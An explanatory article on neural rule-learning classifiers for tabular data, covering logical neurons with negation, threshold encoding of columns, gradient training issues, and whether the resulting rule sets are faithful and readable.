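# Neural networks that learn logical rule sets with negation from tabular data, and whether people can read the rules

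## Rule sets, negation and the claim that the model explains itself

A rule-learning neural network is a classifier that trains like other neural networks, through many small adjustments to numerical weights, and that people can then write out as IF-THEN rules. It works on tables in which each row is a patient, loan applicant or transaction, and each column is one thing recorded about them. For each row it predicts a class, such as "high risk". Its units compute ANDs and ORs of true-or-false conditions, some with a NOT in front, whereas an ordinary network uses layers of weighted sums that mean little to a reader. The finished model therefore looks much like a clinical guideline or a lending policy.

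*Interpretable Two-level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2015) quotes a medical model that puts a 45-year-old man's ten-year risk of coronary heart disease below 5 per cent if he does not smoke, or if his total cholesterol is under 160 and his systolic blood pressure is under 140. The model consists only of this rule, so a doctor can apply it without a computer. The doctor can also see at once that it rates every non-smoker as low-risk whatever his cholesterol, which is a good reason to distrust it.

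Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, call rule sets of this kind inherently interpretable because the rule that matched a case also serves as the explanation for the prediction. This claim is too strong as stated. A printed rule set can match the model's computation without describing the process that produced the data, and even one that does both can be too hard for people to follow.

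### The logical vocabulary

A binarised feature is a true-or-false condition made from a table column, such as "age over 40" or "colour is red". A literal is a binarised feature or its negation, so "smoker" and "NOT smoker" are two literals on one feature. A conjunction (AND) is true when all its parts are true, a disjunction (OR) is true when at least one part is, and negation (NOT) swaps true and false. With 1 for true and 0 for false, *Neural Logic Rule Layers* (2019) defines x AND y as the product xy, x OR y as x + y − xy, and NOT x as 1 − x. These formulas also accept numbers between 0 and 1, which makes it possible to train the network by small adjustments.

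A rule is a conjunction of literals. A rule set is an unordered collection of rules that together give a prediction. The simplest kind predicts "yes" when at least one rule holds. This kind is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs. Conjunctive normal form (CNF) is the reverse, an AND of ORs. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) gives a DNF example in which credit risk is high if the applicant has fewer than 5 accounts, OR has at least 7 accounts AND a debt above $1,000.

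A rule list looks similar to a rule set, but its rules are ordered, and the first one that holds determines the prediction. The third rule therefore applies only to rows that match neither of the first two, and a reader has to keep those two negations in mind.

De Morgan's laws say how NOT passes through a bracket:

- NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b).
- NOT (a OR b) is the same as (NOT a) AND (NOT b).

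If a bank lends only to people with a salary AND a clean record, it refuses anyone who lacks a salary OR lacks a clean record. This follows from De Morgan's laws. Su and colleagues use the same laws to get DNF rules from a learner written only for CNF, by negating every feature and every label before training.

In a formula built only from AND and OR, changing an input from false to true can never change the output from true to false, so the formula cannot express even "NOT smoker". Wei and Zhu (2024) make this criticism of most earlier neural rule learners in *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators*. Su and colleagues note that with negated features, two levels of logic are enough to express any true-or-false function of the inputs.

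A DNF rule set can be sufficient without being short. *Learning Algorithms via Neural Logic Networks* (Payani and Fekri, 2019) gives the example of the CNF formula (x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4) AND so on through n features, which needs 2^(n/2) rules in DNF. With 20 features, ten two-variable clauses become 1,024 rules.

### An example with four features

Wei and Zhu test their network on data that they generate from known formulas. One of these is

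(x1 OR x2) AND NOT x3 AND x4.

Read x1 as "has a salary", x2 as "has a guarantor", x3 as "defaulted recently" and x4 as "has proof of identity", and it could pass for a lending policy. The formula is already in CNF, with three clauses, two of which contain a single literal. To get DNF, multiply out the bracket as in school algebra. The result is two rules:

- x1 AND NOT x3 AND x4
- x2 AND NOT x3 AND x4

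Four true-or-false features allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 inputs. The grid gives the value of the formula on each.

| | x3=0, x4=0 | x3=0, x4=1 | x3=1, x4=0 | x3=1, x4=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1=0, x2=0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1=0, x2=1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| x1=1, x2=0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| x1=1, x2=1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |

The formula is true on 3 of the 16 inputs. The two DNF rules cover two inputs each and share one, the applicant with both a salary and a guarantor, so the count is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

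This small example shows how little accuracy can reveal about the logic a model has learned. If all 16 inputs are equally common, a model that always answers "no" is right on 13 of them. A model that has learned everything except the negation, (x1 OR x2) AND x4, is also right on 13, because its only errors are accepting three defaulters. Different rule sets can also compute the same function. For example, adding NOT x1 to the second rule removes its overlap with the first but changes no answer.

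### Rules drawn out afterwards and rules built in

One of the two ways to get rules from a neural network is to train an ordinary, opaque network and extract rules from it later. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) divides the methods for this into two families. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box, query it on many inputs and fit a simple model to its outputs. Decompositional methods work out what each neuron does and combine the results.

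Sealed-box extraction can introduce errors that are easy to miss. Suppose an opaque network computes the four-feature formula perfectly, but a simple model fitted to its answers yields only "x1 AND NOT x3 AND x4". The two agree on 15 of 16 inputs. They disagree on the applicant with a guarantor and no salary, whom the network accepts and the extracted rule rejects.

Lal and Mithal's own method is decompositional, and its rules give the same prediction as the network on every input. They illustrate it with a small network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). From the network's weights, they derive two rules for "ripe": red AND big, red AND medium. With negation, the single rule red AND NOT small would replace both. The usual drawback of decompositional methods is the length of their output, and Lal and Mithal describe them as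 more faithful to the network but harder to understand than pedagogical methods.

The other way is to give the network a structure that is already a set of rules. In Qiao and colleagues' DR-Net, each neuron in the first layer stands for one rule. A positive weight means that the rule includes the feature, a negative weight means that it includes the feature's negation, and a zero means that it ignores the feature, so the rules can be read from the weights without approximation. In *TT-Sparse*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) call the goal "global and exact" interpretability, meaning that one set of rules governs all inputs and reproduces the model's inference without error. Lal and Mithal's extraction method is also exact, but a built-in structure lets training shape the rules as they form by penalizing every extra rule and literal, while extraction works with a network that is already trained.

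The demand for explanations comes from people who must act on a prediction and answer for it. Su and colleagues argue that a doctor who receives a "high risk" prediction needs to know the factors behind it to compare them with medical knowledge, choose a treatment and talk to the patient. Fraud investigators need reasons that justify opening an audit. In credit, Lal and Mithal add a legal reason, as they read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. An explanation that only approximates the model can lead any of these people to check or defend a reason that played no part in the prediction.

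Wei and Zhu give the example of a loan applicant with a credit score of 720, an income of $65,000 and a debt ratio of 0.22. The applicant satisfies the rule "(score at least 700 OR income at least $60,000) AND debt ratio at most 0.5", and the network weighs this together with a second rule to reach "approved". A clerk could repeat that reasoning to the applicant, and an auditor could check the rules for forbidden columns. Such a check matters to Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), who in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* want assurance that gender or ethnicity did not drive a decision. The absence of the column is only partial assurance, since a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Openness also has a drawback in security work. Wei and Zhu concede that people could use the rules to game the system, and a fraudster who knows a threshold can stay just within it.

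### Faithful, correct, readable

Faithfulness means that the printed rules describe what the deployed model computes. It is measured by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the model give the same output. Recovery means that the learned rules are the ones that generated the data, or are logically equivalent to them. Readability is how well people can understand, apply and check the rules, which must be tested with people.

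Rules can be faithful to a model and still be unreadable. *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* (2020) prints a circuit over blood pressure and haemoglobin values. Its line numbers run past 140, and each line is a small AND of earlier lines or their negations. Three of the lines concern two bits of the systolic blood pressure. The first is true when both bits are off, the second when both are on, and the third when neither of the first two lines is true, which means exactly one bit is on. A careful reader can decode this, but then has to work out what one of two bits being on means medically. If a hospital used this circuit as its model, the printout would be perfectly faithful, but it is hard to imagine a doctor checking it.

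Rules can be readable and describe the model exactly but still be wrong. For the lending formula, suppose the bank's records contain no defaulters, so x3 is 0 in every row. A network may then learn (x1 OR x2) AND x4. This rule is correct on every row the bank has, but it would also accept defaulters who meet its conditions.

Even with complete data, perfect prediction does not prove that a network has recovered the underlying rules. Perreault and colleagues trained two networks to tell from a finished tic-tac-toe board whether X had won. Their own network, made only of AND and OR nodes, produced the rules of the game. The other, the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which combines its rules in a weighted sum, spread the game's logic across its hidden layer. Yet RRL scored perfectly on tic-tac-toe in Wei and Zhu's tests.

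The rules can even describe the data correctly while misdescribing the model. Many of these networks are trained with continuous weights (the soft model) and then discretised, which fixes every choice to yes or no (the hard model). Suppose the hard model recovers exactly the rule behind the data, "(x1 OR x2) AND NOT x3 AND x4", but the bank keeps running the soft model, in which a half-learned NOT x3 still lets some defaulters through. The recovered rule then misdescribes the system that makes the bank's decisions.

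### Where these networks come from

The idea that a neuron computes a piece of logic is as old as the artificial neuron. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) treats a neuron's firing as a proposition built from other neurons' propositions with AND or OR, with or without NOT. One of its examples uses a DNF formula with a negation to model the illusion that a cold object touching the skin for a moment feels hot. The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, OR if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier AND NOT two steps earlier. The calculus assumes that the net's structure stays fixed, so its nets do not learn.

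Half a century later, fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, made the connections trainable. Pedrycz (1994), in *Neural Networks*, describes the AND and OR neurons he had introduced in 1993, with the complement 1 − x as negation. In his AND neuron, a weight near 1 nearly removes an input, contrary to what a reader would guess. In 2019, Payani and Fekri developed similar neurons in which a weight of 1 includes an input and 0 leaves it out, so that people can read the formula from the weights. Their second paper that year, *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks*, explains that they wanted an explicit representation because an ordinary network can in theory learn any Boolean function but does not represent it explicitly.

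They mostly aimed to learn programs, such as sorting and decimal multiplication. Work on tables began with *Transparent Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization* (2019), by Zhuo Wang and colleagues, whose group followed it with RRL in 2021. DR-Net appeared the same year, and the networks of Wei and Zhu, Perreault and colleagues, and Soegeng and colleagues came later.

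Neural rule learners compete with methods that use no neural network. Greedy covering finds one good rule, removes the examples it covers and repeats on the rest, without revisiting earlier choices. Integer programming chooses all the rules together by solving one optimisation problem. Dash and colleagues give every possible rule a yes-or-no variable and minimise errors within a fixed limit on complexity. The number of possible rules grows quickly, because each feature can enter a rule plain, negated or not at all. There are 80 possible rules for 4 features and about 5 × 10^47 for 100, so the method has to approximate on tables with many features. Qiao and colleagues hoped that gradient training would search this space without a pre-selected list of candidate rules, using the optimisers and hardware of deep learning.

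Results so far are mixed. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, find that gradient-trained rule learners often perform worse than classical ones. Random rules with learned weights were more accurate than every published gradient-trained rule learner they tested. The results are more favorable in Wei and Zhu's comparison on 13 datasets, where their network and RRL have the two best average ranks, although DR-Net ranks below C4.5, a decision-tree method from 1993. In both papers, the best rule learner is the authors' own.

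## Turning table columns into true-or-false conditions

The neurons in a rule network work with truth values, but tables mostly hold data such as ages, amounts and job titles, so the first step is to turn each column into one or more binarised features. If two rows have the same truth values on every binarised feature, no rule learned afterwards can tell them apart.

For a column of categories, the usual method is one-hot encoding, which creates one condition per category, such as "job = clerk". For a column of numbers, a threshold gives a condition such as "age > 30". Take three loan applicants, one of whom left the job field blank:

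| Applicant | Age | Job |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | technician |
| B | 45 | clerk |
| C | 67 | (blank) |

With thresholds at 30 and 60, the table becomes:

| Applicant | age > 30 | age > 60 | job = technician | job = clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rule "age > 30 AND NOT age > 60" now picks out B. It would also pick out clerks aged 31 and 59, and no rule could separate those two because their rows are identical. C has a 0 under both jobs because a blank matches no category.

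### Fixed and random thresholds

The simplest way to choose thresholds is to divide each column into bins before training. The bins can have equal widths, or a clustering method such as k-means can group nearby values. Entropy binning uses the labels to place the cuts so that each bin mixes the classes as little as possible. Xu, Walter and Vreeken (2025), in *Neural Rule Lists*, object that any binning before training loses information. If one bin runs from 40 to 50 but the risk changes at 43, the network cannot distinguish 42 from 44.

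RRL, described in *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), draws many thresholds at random instead of choosing them carefully. For each numerical column, it draws k lower bounds and k upper bounds from the column's range. Each lower bound T gives a condition "x > T", and each upper bound H gives "x < H". A rule can combine one of each to describe an interval, such as "36 < age < 60" in one of the paper's rules about bank customers. Some pairs are useless because they are never true, like "age > 60 AND age < 36", or always true, like "age > 36 OR age < 60".

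Perreault and colleagues describe RRL's bounds as learnable, but Wang and colleagues state that they are not trainable. Training only chooses which bounds each rule uses. Wei and Zhu use the same scheme in their Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators (RNS). The scheme's drawback is that it creates many conditions. With 15 lower and 15 upper bounds per column, the 561 columns of sensor readings in one dataset become 16,830 binarised features.

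Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results of two older rule learners on numerical tables to dividing the columns into ranges before training. On a letter-recognition dataset, RRL has an F1 score of 96.15, while the older learners score 84.96 and 64.32. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and balances missed cases against false alarms.) The explanation is plausible, but RRL also differs from both in its structure and training, and C4.5, which chooses its thresholds while it grows a decision tree, reaches only 88.20.

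### Learned thresholds

Gradient training cannot adjust a hard threshold. Shifting "age > 40" to "age > 40.1" usually doesn't change the answer for any row, so the gradient is zero. Networks that learn their thresholds therefore replace the hard cutoff with a gradual one for at least part of training.

Perreault and colleagues use what they call fuzzy dichotomies. The truth of "x is above B" is

σ(α(x − B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

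The network learns both the boundary B and the sharpness α. With B = 40 and α = 1, the condition "over 40" has a truth of 0.5 at age 40, 0.73 at 41 and 0.99 at 45. With α = 0.2, its truth at 45 is only 0.73. The slope of this curve with respect to B has size ασ(1 − σ), which for α = 1 is 0.25 at age 40 and less than 0.01 at age 45. Training therefore moves a boundary mostly in response to the rows near it.

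Since NOT turns "above B" into "below B", the network needs only one kind of bound. It combines these conditions into intervals and the intervals into collections, so one rule can cover, for example, objects that weigh less than 0.1 or between 10 and 15. After training, the method fixes the logical weights to −1, 0 or 1 and then briefly retrains the boundaries and their sharpness. The boundaries stay soft in the finished model.

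In NeuRules, the network of Xu and colleagues, the boundaries start soft and end hard. Each rule has its own lower bound a and upper bound b for each column, so one rule can use "18 < age < 30" and another "16 < age < 24". During training, the truth of such a condition is

1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/t) + e^((x − b)/t)).

The temperature t controls how gradually a condition changes between false and true at the edges of its interval. For the interval from 18 to 30, an age of 20 has a truth value of 0.73 at t = 2 and 0.98 at t = 0.5, while an age of 16 falls from 0.27 to 0.02. Training lowers t step by step until the conditions are practically true or false, and the final rule list uses the plain thresholds. *Learning to Binarize Continuous Features for Neuro-Rule Networks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AutoInt, which also learns its bins together with the rest of the model.

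FLARE, the rule learner that Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez published in November 2026, replaces thresholds with named ranges that overlap. With three labels, a column has a stretch where "low" is fully true, then a ramp where "low" fades out as "medium" fades in, and the pattern repeats up to "high". The labels' degrees of truth add up to 1 at every value. Training adjusts the lengths of the stretches and ramps, and all rules share the resulting ranges. A rule can also use "at most medium" or "at least medium" as a condition.

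In one example on census data, a 27-year-old is "young" to degree 0.92 and "young adult" to degree 0.08. The model has one rule worth 1.13 points for "young" and another worth 0.47 points for "young adult". Weighted by these degrees, the two rules contribute about 1.08 points in total.

Named ranges are pleasant to read but hard to check without the numbers behind them. When the same model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, a "high" capital gain adds 3.42 points towards the lower income class, while a "very high" one adds 3.94 points towards the higher class. To judge whether that reversal makes sense, a reader needs to know the dollar amount at which it happens.

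### Comparing the methods

Wei and Zhu trained RNS with four binning methods on two datasets. One contains readings from people's smartphones during different activities, and the other describes customers whom a bank phoned to sell a deposit. The F1 scores were:

| Binning method | Activity | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Random bounds | 98.80 | 77.18 |
| Entropy | 97.09 | 77.02 |
| Learned (AutoInt) | 95.62 | 75.59 |
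| K-means | 92.71 | 74.37 |

Wei and Zhu suggest that randomness prevents overfitting and that k-means does poorly because it ignores the labels, but they do not test either explanation. Random bounds also lead entropy by only a small margin. Elsewhere in the paper, RNS with random bounds has two scores on the activity data, 98.37 and 99.49, which differ by 1.1 points even though the method is nominally the same. K-means is far enough behind that the gap is credible.

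The AutoInt result conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' report that AutoInt improves the performance of neuro-rule networks. Two datasets and one network are too little evidence to resolve the conflict. In the larger comparison by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, on up to 42 datasets, RRL with its random bounds averages 69.99 and NeuRules with its learned ones averages 65.83. These systems differ in much more than their thresholds, but learned thresholds alone are clearly not enough to make a rule learner accurate. For FLARE, the learned ranges, the "at most" and "at least" conditions and a third condition per rule add about half a point in total, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

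### What NOT means after encoding

The negation of "age > 60" is "age at most 60", which most readers would not recognise as a negation. A network with both lower and upper bounds can express nearly the same condition without a NOT. One of Wei and Zhu's formulas for the bank data contains both "NOT age > 67.87" and "age < 66.97", which differ only for customers of about 67. The number of NOT signs in a printed rule set is therefore a poor measure of how much negation the model uses.

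Negating an interval has a larger effect because it can produce two separate groups. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (18 < age < 30) means "at most 18 OR at least 30". Negating FLARE's "medium" range also produces two groups, "low or high", while negating "low" produces only one, "at least medium".

For categories, a negated condition is much broader than a plain one. With twelve jobs, "job = technician" selects one and "NOT job = technician" selects the other eleven. A DNF rule set without negation would need eleven rules to cover those eleven jobs. Perreault and colleagues avoid this repetition without using negation, by letting each rule form its own group of categories joined by OR. A rule for "anyone but a technician" then lists all the other jobs.

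A negated condition can also be true when the value is missing. In the three-row table, "NOT job = technician" is true for B, who is a clerk, and for C, whose job the bank doesn't know. It would also be true for an applicant whose job never occurred in the training data. Numeric columns have the same problem. Most software treats any comparison with a missing number as false, so for a missing age, "age > 60" is false and its negation, "age at most 60", is true.

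What happens to C depends on how the system handles blanks:

- Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez fill them in before training, using the median for numbers and the most frequent value for categories. If technician is the most common job, C becomes a technician and "NOT job = technician" turns false.
- The bank data has "unknown" as a category of its own. "NOT job = unknown" then means that the bank has a job on record, while "NOT job = technician" still includes the unknowns.
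- Perreault and colleagues give each rule a learned weight for a missing value, which estimates the probability that the true value would have satisfied the condition. If a rule requires "clerk or manager" and the weight is 0.3, C satisfies that condition to degree 0.3.

The third method keeps the most information, but the weight stays a fraction in the finished model, and anyone applying the rule by hand needs to know that weight. With the other two methods, a reader only needs to know which convention applies. The printed condition includes neither the weight nor the convention.

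### When the conditions do not fit the data

Suppose the true rule is "age > 40" and the available thresholds are 35 and 45. The condition "age > 45" misses people aged 41 to 45. The network can recover some of them with an extra rule, such as "age > 35 AND job = manager", if most managers aged 36 to 45 are over 40. The extra rule raises accuracy, but it includes a condition on job, which is irrelevant to the true rule. Wei and Zhu's tests of whether RNS recovers known formulas use only true-or-false features, so they don't measure how well it recovers a numerical threshold.

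Random bounds make such gaps likely. If a column runs from 0 to 100 and the true threshold is 50, the nearest of 15 uniformly drawn lower bounds is about 3 away on average. A network with NOT can also use the 15 upper bounds, because NOT (x < H) means "x at least H", and this halves the average distance to about 1.6. The problem is worse in skewed columns. If account balances run up to $100,000 but most customers have less than $2,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of 15 uniform bounds falls below $2,000. FLARE reduces this problem by spacing its initial ranges according to the number of rows they contain.

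Adding thresholds narrows the gaps between them but produces near-duplicates. Among 30 bounds drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100, the closest two are on average about 0.1 apart. On a column of whole numbers, conditions using these two bounds usually give the same answer for every row, so the network can build two rules that look different but mean the same thing.

The formula with the two age limits shows how confusing this becomes. It joins eight rules by OR, and all eight contain a condition on the length of the phone call, with cut-offs at 19.057, 59.781, 146.719 and 850.975. One rule is "duration > 59.781 AND NOT job = unknown". Four of the others require calls at least that long, so they can add only customers whose job is unknown. One of those four also excludes housemaids and the self-employed, which has no effect because the customers it could add have no recorded job. Another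 formula for the same data contains "day < 33.738", which is true on every day of the month.

Soft boundaries cause a different problem, because conditions are only partly true for cases near them. With fuzzy dichotomies, a person exactly at the boundary satisfies "over 40" and "NOT over 40" to degree 0.5 each. Multiplying the two gives 0.25 for a contradiction that should be 0. A rule with three half-true conditions has a truth of only 0.125, although the person is on the borderline of each.

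Such cases can be common. By default, FLARE gives each numerical column seven labels separated by six ramps. At the start of training, each ramp covers as many training rows as each stretch where a label is fully true, so 6/13 of the rows, or 46 per cent, lie on a ramp. In the census example, a 40-hour working week ends up counting as "low or lower" to degree 0.19, but a clerk with only the printed rule would have to answer yes or no.

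## Building and training neurons that compute AND and OR

Once a table's columns are true-or-false conditions, the network needs neurons that combine them into rules. Each neuron selects some of its inputs and computes their AND or OR. This takes a few lines of code in the finished hard model. Training is more difficult because it adjusts weights in small steps, whereas a condition is either in a rule or out of it.

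Suppose a loan applicant has a salary (1), no guarantor (0) and no proof of identity (0). A neuron should use the salary and the proof of identity but ignore the guarantor. For this applicant, "salary AND identity" is false and "salary OR identity" is true.

### Four designs for a logical neuron

The neurons of Payani and Fekri, which Wang and colleagues adopt in RRL, multiply one factor per input. Each input x has a weight w between 0 and 1:

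AND = product of (1 − w(1 − x))

OR = 1 − product of (1 − wx)

A weight of 0 makes an input's factor 1, so the input has no effect. An input with a weight of 1 makes the AND 0 if it is false and the OR 1 if it is true. A weight between 0 and 1 includes the input only partly. If the weights are 1 for the salary, 0 for the guarantor and 0.7 for the proof of identity, the AND is 1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.3.

Perreault and colleagues multiply the product by a number that accounts for information missing from the table. Suppose the bank also interviews applicants but does not record the result, and 80 per cent of those with a salary and proof of identity pass. The AND then multiplies its product by 0.8, so it outputs 0.8 for an applicant who meets every listed condition. A similar number in the OR gives the probability that the OR is true for some unrecorded reason.

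DR-Net uses a sum. Its AND neuron computes

y = sum of wx − sum of the positive weights + 1

and outputs 1 if y is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. A negative weight stands for a negated condition. The formula is easier to understand in another form: y equals 1 minus the total size of the weights whose conditions fail. It reaches 1 only when none fails, so the size of a weight makes no difference to the finished rule. A condition with a weight of 0.001 blocks an applicant as firmly as one with a weight of 5. DR-Net's single OR neuron counts the selected rules that hold, subtracts 0.5 and predicts "yes" if the result is positive.

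In RNS, true is +1 and false is −1. An AND neuron outputs the minimum of its connected inputs, and an OR neuron outputs the maximum. An input is connected if its weight is positive.

TT-Sparse gives each neuron a fixed number of inputs, k, and the network selects those inputs during training. The neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant bias, and outputs 1 if the total is positive. After training, Soegeng and colleagues run all 2^k input combinations through the neuron to get its truth table, then turn the table into a formula.

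This is how each design handles the applicant:

| Design | salary AND identity | salary OR identity |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted product, weights 1, 0, 1 | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 − (0 × 1 × 1) = 1 |
| DR-Net, AND weights 0.8, 0, 0.5 | 0.8 − 1.3 + 1 = 0.5, so 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so 1 |
| RNS | min(+1, −1) = −1 | max(+1, −1) = +1 |
| TT-Sparse, weights 1 and 1 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so 1 |

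In the DR-Net row, the OR treats "salary" and "identity" as two rules with one condition each. In the TT-Sparse row, only the bias differs between the two columns.

### What a truth-table neuron can hold

A single TT-Sparse neuron can compute more than a plain AND or OR, including the whole lending formula, (x1 OR x2) AND NOT x3 AND x4. One set of weights that works is 1 each for the salary and the guarantor, −2 for a recent default and 2 for proof of identity, with a bias of −2.5. An applicant with a salary, proof of identity and no default scores 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5, which is positive. A default lowers the score to −1.5.

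Soegeng and colleagues present truth-table neurons as able to represent any Boolean function of their inputs, but acknowledge among the limitations that their standard neuron cannot. For example, it cannot represent the ordinary rule "(salary AND identity) OR (guarantor AND property)". If the four weights are a, b, c and d, in that order, and the bias is t, then a + b + t and c + d + t must both be positive, because the neuron must accept applicants who have only the first pair or only the second. It must reject applicants who have only a salary and a guarantor, or only proof of identity and property, so neither a + c + t nor b + d + t can be positive. But the first two sums and the last two both add up to a + b + c + d + 2t, which cannot be both positive and not positive.

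To measure the limit, Soegeng and colleagues trained single neurons on all 256 Boolean functions of three inputs. The standard neuron fitted 104 of them (40.6 per cent). A deeper version, with a small hidden layer inside each neuron, fitted all 256. But the standard neuron gave better predictions on 24 of 27 real tabular datasets. Soegeng and colleagues think its simplicity protects it from fitting noise. The deeper neuron may also be harder to train, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

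The weighted sum also needs fewer parameters. With six inputs it has six weights and a bias, while a neuron that stores its truth table directly needs 64 numbers. An earlier network of logic gates, DiffLogicNet, learns a probability for every possible function of a gate's inputs. This is practical for two inputs, which have 16 possible functions, but not for six, which have about 1.8 × 10^19.

### Fixed and learned operators

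DR-Net's first layer contains only ANDs and its second layer is a single OR, so it always learns a DNF rule set. Every logical layer in RRL contains both AND and OR neurons. With two such layers, RRL can feed ANDs into an OR to get DNF, or ORs into an AND to get CNF. Having both options can make the learned formula much shorter, since a short CNF formula can need over a thousand rules in DNF.

Each neuron in RNS has an extra learned weight, and it computes an AND if this weight is positive and an OR otherwise. Wei and Zhu argue that fixed operators prevent a network from finding the best logical structure for each dataset. This is a good argument against DR-Net, but it is weaker against RRL, which has both operators available and only has to learn which neurons to use. The main advantage of the learned operator over RRL's layout is that the network doesn't need unused neurons of each kind.

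RNS also lets a neuron in the second of its two logical layers connect to a neuron in the first only if their operators differ. An AND of ANDs is a longer AND, so this constraint removes connections that neither CNF nor DNF needs. RNS can still represent the lending formula with a second-layer AND that combines three first-layer ORs. One OR computes "x1 OR x2", and the other two have a single input each, which is NOT x3 for one and x4 for the other.

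How many connections the constraint removes depends on the mix of operators. With 64 neurons per layer, half ANDs and half ORs, it removes half of the 4,096 possible connections, leaving 2 × 32 × 32 = 2,048. If the first layer has only ANDs and the second only ORs, it removes none.

A small change to the weight that sets a second-layer neuron's operator can replace all the neuron's inputs. If the neuron switches from AND to OR, the constraint removes its connections to first-layer ORs and allows connections to first-layer ANDs instead. Training updates a connection's weight only while the constraint allows the connection, so the weights of the new connections may be long out of date.

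Wei and Zhu tested the constraint by removing it:

| | F1, activity | F1, bank | Training time, activity | Training time, bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the constraint | 98.37 | 77.18 | 87 min | 64 min |
| Without it | 97.81 | 76.36 | 98 min | 85 min |

The time saved is the clearer benefit, at about 11 per cent on the activity data and 25 per cent on the bank data. F1 rises by 0.56 points on the activity data, which is only half the unexplained gap between the full model's two scores there. On the bank data it rises by 0.82 points, more than the corresponding gap of 0.44.

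The RNS ablation study doesn't include a version with fixed operators, so it doesn't measure the effect of learning which operator to use, the feature the network is named after. Comparing RNS with RRL can't isolate that effect either, because the two networks also differ in negation, in the functions they use for AND and OR, and in training.

### Why products train badly

Gradient training uses the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. For the weighted product, the derivative of the AND with respect to one weight is (x − 1), where x is that weight's input, times the factors of all the other inputs. With many inputs, this derivative includes many factors below 1.

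An AND with 50 inputs, all weights at 0.5 and 25 inputs false, outputs 0.5^25, or about 3 in 100 million, because each true input contributes a factor of 1 and each false one a factor of 0.5. The derivative is about −6 in 100 million for the weight on a false input and exactly 0 for the weight on a true input. With a learning rate of 0.01, which scales each adjustment, plain gradient descent would need more than 800 million steps at that pace to bring a weight from 0.5 to 1. In an OR with the same number of inputs and the same weights, 25 true inputs put the output within 3 in 100 million of 1, where it barely responds to any weight.

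Small starting weights help, but not enough when an AND has many inputs. With all weights at 0.05, the same AND outputs 0.28 and trains normally. With 1,000 inputs, half of them false, the output falls to 7 in a trillion. Wang and colleagues report that their group's earlier network started with small weights and that its gradients still vanished with hundreds of features. Random thresholds can easily produce thousands of features.

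Their remedy in RRL is to pass the product v through another function,

P(v) = 1 / (1 − ln v),

which is 1 when v is 1 and approaches 0 very slowly. For the AND with 50 inputs, it turns 3 in 100 million into 0.055. The derivative for the weight on a false input becomes −0.006, about 100,000 times as large as before.

In exchange, the soft AND never reaches 0. RRL adds a tiny constant, such as 10^−10, to every factor to keep the logarithm finite, so an AND with a weight of 1 on a false input still outputs about 0.04. The hard model uses the exact AND, so only the soft model that RRL uses for training has this error.

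The remedy matters only for neurons with many active inputs. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tried the same kind of gradient in FLARE, whose rules have at most three conditions. Over 42 datasets, it changed the average score by −0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Limiting rule length therefore makes rules easier to train as well as shorter to read.

### What the minimum and maximum change

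Wei and Zhu attribute vanishing gradients to the multiplication and to the use of 0 for false. A neuron that outputs 0 can also cancel gradients in the next layer. RNS avoids both problems by taking a minimum or maximum instead of multiplying, and by using +1 and −1 for true and false.

A minimum has a derivative of 1 for its smallest input and 0 for the rest. When several inputs tie for smallest, RNS divides the 1 equally among them. In the AND with 50 connected inputs, the 25 false ones tie at −1, so each gets a derivative of 1/25, or 0.04. With the weighted product, the derivative for a false input is about 3 in 100 million, which is less than a millionth as large.

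The claim that this design prevents vanishing gradients is largely right for a single neuron, because the shares of the gradient always add up to 1. Each share still shrinks as the number of ties grows, and with 5,000 false inputs it is 0.0002. The true inputs receive no gradient, just as their weights receive none from the product.

A more basic objection is that RNS gets a usable gradient by overstating the influence of each input. If 25 inputs of an AND are false and one of them becomes true, the AND is still false. That input has no real effect, so the tiny gradient of the product is more accurate. Overstating the influence can be worthwhile, because the AND could become true if many inputs changed together, but it can also push weights in directions that improve nothing.

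Wei and Zhu's convergence proof does not answer the objection, because it covers a simplified network with one logical layer and assumes that the substitute gradient points in roughly the same direction as the true one, which is the point in doubt. Their training curves are better evidence. The error falls steadily on eight datasets, within 50 passes through the data on the small wine dataset and within 200 to 300 on the larger ones, so RNS clearly does train. But the ablation study does not test products in place of the minimum and maximum in the same network, so it does not show how much of this result is due to the minimum and maximum.

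### Training a yes-or-no choice

Replacing the product still leaves a hard model with step functions, such as "connected if the weight is above 0", which give no usable gradient. Hard thresholds on a column have the same problem.

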